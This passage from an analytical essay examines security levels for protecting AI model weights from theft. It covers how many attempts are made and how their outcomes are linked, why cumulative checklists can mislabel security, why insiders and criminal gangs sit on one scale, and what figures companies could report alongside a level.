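A model's capabilities can raise both its security level and the number of people who want to steal it. Companies plan stronger protection for more dangerous models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the leading closed models as attractive targets for everyone from amateur hackers to states. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies are recruiting from US intelligence as foreign spies target them.

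Many attempts may therefore occur together with a low chance of success for each, just as frequent events occur with mild harm in Cox's proof about negative correlation. Here too, the correlation alone doesn't determine which risk is greater. When the chances are small, the chance of at least one theft is close to n × p, the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds. A model at a higher level is then at lower risk only if the number of attempts rises by a smaller factor than the chance per attempt falls. In the example, the chance per attempt falls by a factor of five, but the number of attempts rises by a factor of 30.

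Strong protection can also deter attackers. If two companies have almost equally good models, one at SL4 and the other at SL2, a thief who would be happy with either will try the SL2 company because it is the easier target. The SL4 company then faces fewer attempts, and each is less likely to succeed. This effect should be weakest for a model with no close rival, since a thief who wants its capabilities can't get them by stealing a different model.

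The number of attempts can also change while the defences stay the same. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) states that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individual attackers. If this is right, more people can mount operations that once needed a large team, and a system that stays at SL3 or SL4 may face more such attempts each year.

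The record of past thefts doesn't yet show how large these effects are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no thefts of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. The cases that RAND counted in 2024 were leaks, which the safety report mentions separately. The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that attempts are few or that defences work, because states rarely reveal their successes. If 30 operations each had a 10% chance of success and only one theft in ten became public, the chance of hearing about no thefts would still be 74%.

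### Attempts that are not independent

The figure of 96% depends heavily on independence. All 30 operations face the same system, so a flaw that lets one in may let in others, and a system without such flaws may stop them all. In each row below, an operation has an average chance of 10%, but the results are linked in different ways:

| How the results are linked | Chance of at least one theft in 30 operations |
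|---|---|
| They are independent | 96% |
| There is a 25% chance of a flaw that gives each operation a 30% chance; without it, each has about 3.3% | 73% |
| There is a 20% chance of a flaw that gives each operation a 50% chance; without it, none can succeed | 20% |
| All succeed or all fail | 10% |

In the last two rows, the SL4 system is safer than the SL3 system with its single 50% attempt, so the reversal disappears. Attackers who all use the same AI model may be close to these cases because they are likely to miss the same weaknesses. State agencies that develop different tools in secret are probably closer to the first two rows.

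The company and the attackers can also learn from a failed operation. If the company detected every failure and halved the next operation's chance of success each time, the total chance of theft would level off at about 19%, however many operations followed. If the company noticed nothing and the attackers used each failure to improve, the total chance could exceed 96%.

### One missing measure

Partial compliance can also give the more secure system a lower level. Suppose system X has every measure in the SL3 benchmark. System Y has all the measures that SL3 adds and most of those that SL4 adds, but lacks one from SL2. Because the benchmarks are cumulative, Y meets only the SL1 benchmark, two levels below X. Y may still be more secure than X, depending on which measure is missing.

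The SL2 benchmark requires a company to monitor and control copies of the weights across its network. If Y lacks this measure, a copy from an old experiment may be on a forgotten server, and isolated storage and limits on output then protect only the official copy. RAND warns that thieves can steal the weights if less secure copies exist, even when security is otherwise comprehensive. It estimates that gangs have a 40% to 60% chance of exploiting such copies at an average company, and that standard state operations have a chance of more than 80%.

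The same benchmark also requires careful disposal of printed materials. The weights would not be among them, since one terabyte at 3,000 characters a page would fill more than 300 million pages. A discarded page might contain a password or a network diagram, but Y's other defences would probably limit the damage.

With some invented chances for each route, the comparison might look like this:

| | X, with all SL3 measures | Y, without control of copies | Y, without careful disposal of paper |
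|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking the main system | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Help from an employee | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Finding a stray copy | 5% | 60% | 2% |
| Attacker's best chance | 20% | 60% | 5% |
| Benchmark met | SL3 | SL1 | SL1 |

Both versions of Y have the same label and the same number of missing measures, but one is three times as easy to rob as X and the other is four times as hard. The checklist can't show which system is safer because it records whether each measure is in place, not how much it reduces an attacker's chance of success.

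Counting the measures instead would treat a shredder as equal to an isolated network. Weighting the measures would be better, but there are no agreed weights. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belong in each benchmark than about which ones contribute most to security, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately don't rank the measures within their levels.

The strict rule is still a sensible default for an outsider. According to Nevo and colleagues, vulnerability to one method of attack is usually enough to compromise a company's security. An auditor who doesn't know how a gap affects the rest of the system should therefore assume it matters. The company does know, so it should be able to challenge that assumption by showing that another measure blocks the same route.

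This problem already affects discussions of the leading companies. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, said they were "not even fully" at that level, which could mean that a company lacks one minor measure or several vital ones.

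Anthropic's August risk report is more informative because it specifies the types of attackers. Mehta reports that the company acknowledged its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers who use advanced techniques. Its protection may still work against ordinary criminals. If so, it can stop some of the attackers in OC3 but not others, which a single level on a five-step scale cannot express.

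### Insiders and gangs on one scale

RAND's OC3 category contains both criminal gangs, which have money and skill, and insiders, who have access. Neither is stronger in every respect, so capacity alone doesn't rank them. RAND grouped them by how much it costs a defender to stop them.

Using one level for both gangs and insiders does little harm when a company meets the whole SL3 benchmark, which combines measures against both. But one company may have vetted its staff and require two people to approve any use of the weights, while its software has serious flaws. Another may have excellent software but let hundreds of employees copy the weights unobserved. Both fall short of SL3 and may be labelled SL2, although the first should worry about gangs and the second about its own staff.

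The feasibility scores make the difference even harder to see. Each score is based on the best attacker for that method, so the OC3 column combines a gang's tools with an insider's access. That is a cautious basis for planning, but there may be no actual attacker who has both.

One good argument for grouping insiders and gangs together is that they can join forces. A gang that bribes a researcher has both money and access. Some defences also work against both. RAND points out that measures against insiders reduce the risk from outsiders who take over an employee's computer or pose as an employee.

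Grouping them also casts doubt on the claim that the categories are nested. By definition, an OC4 operation has all the capacities in OC3, which would include a senior researcher's access. A real state operation usually has to obtain that access first, and RAND gives an OC4 operation no better score for bribery than it gives a gang. A system might therefore stop most state operations that start outside the company, yet one disgruntled researcher could still steal its weights. Such a system wouldn't meet SL4, but tests that only simulate outside attackers wouldn't reveal the shortfall.

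The likelihood of an insider attempt also depends on how many people have access, which has little to do with attackers' budgets. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-1,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tries is 39% if 500 people have access and 2% if 20 do.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts staff on a separate scale of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on each person's access to the protected models and critical infrastructure. Vetting ranges from basic checks at the lowest level to verified interviews with the person and their referees at the top two. Only people at SenL-5 may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and even they have to work in pairs. This scale is still ordinal, but it classifies insiders by their access, which is what makes them dangerous.

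A company can also list the attackers it aims to protect against. The scope of Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, includes criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Such a list can include some state attacks and leave out others, which a single scale can't do. The paper criticises Anthropic for not adding a quantitative threshold for its protection to meet.

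### What to report beside a level

A company could prevent most of these errors by publishing a few facts with its level. For a model in an SL4 system, they might be:

| What to report | Example | Error that it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Standard state operations that start outside the company, with a separate entry for insiders | Assuming that the level covers every kind of attacker |
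| Period | Two years from December 2026 | Comparing one year's risk with five years' |
| Expected attempts | 5 to 15 | Treating resistance as if it were risk |
| Weakest route | A copy on a customer's premises | Averaging over routes or copies |
| Uncertainty | A 1% to 5% chance for each operation by the weakest route | Treating a rough judgement as a measurement |

If the attempts are independent, these figures imply a chance of theft between 5% and 54% over the two years. If all the attempts succeed or fail together, the chance is 1% to 5%. Reporting only "SL4" would hide this uncertainty without reducing it. From the range, the company can also see that it needs to investigate how many attempts to expect and whether they would exploit the same flaw.

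The company can add measurements that don't depend on an ordinal scale, such as the time a thief would need to copy the weights unnoticed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme for moving from SL3 to SL4 that would increase this time from minutes or hours to days or years. A longer theft gives the defender more chances to detect it. If monitoring has an independent 10% chance each day of detecting a theft in progress, it will detect a one-hour theft less than 1% of the time and a 30-day theft 96% of the time.

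A company can't safely publish which of its routes is weakest, and RAND accepts that companies hold security information they can't responsibly share. They could give that entry to a regulator or auditor in confidence and publish the others. The expected number of attempts is hard to estimate because the best evidence about other states' plans is usually secret. According to Mehta, Rosen argues that AI companies would benefit from access to classified threat assessments. Until they have that access, companies should give a wide range rather than leave the entry blank, because readers may take a blank to mean that every model faces the same number of attempts.
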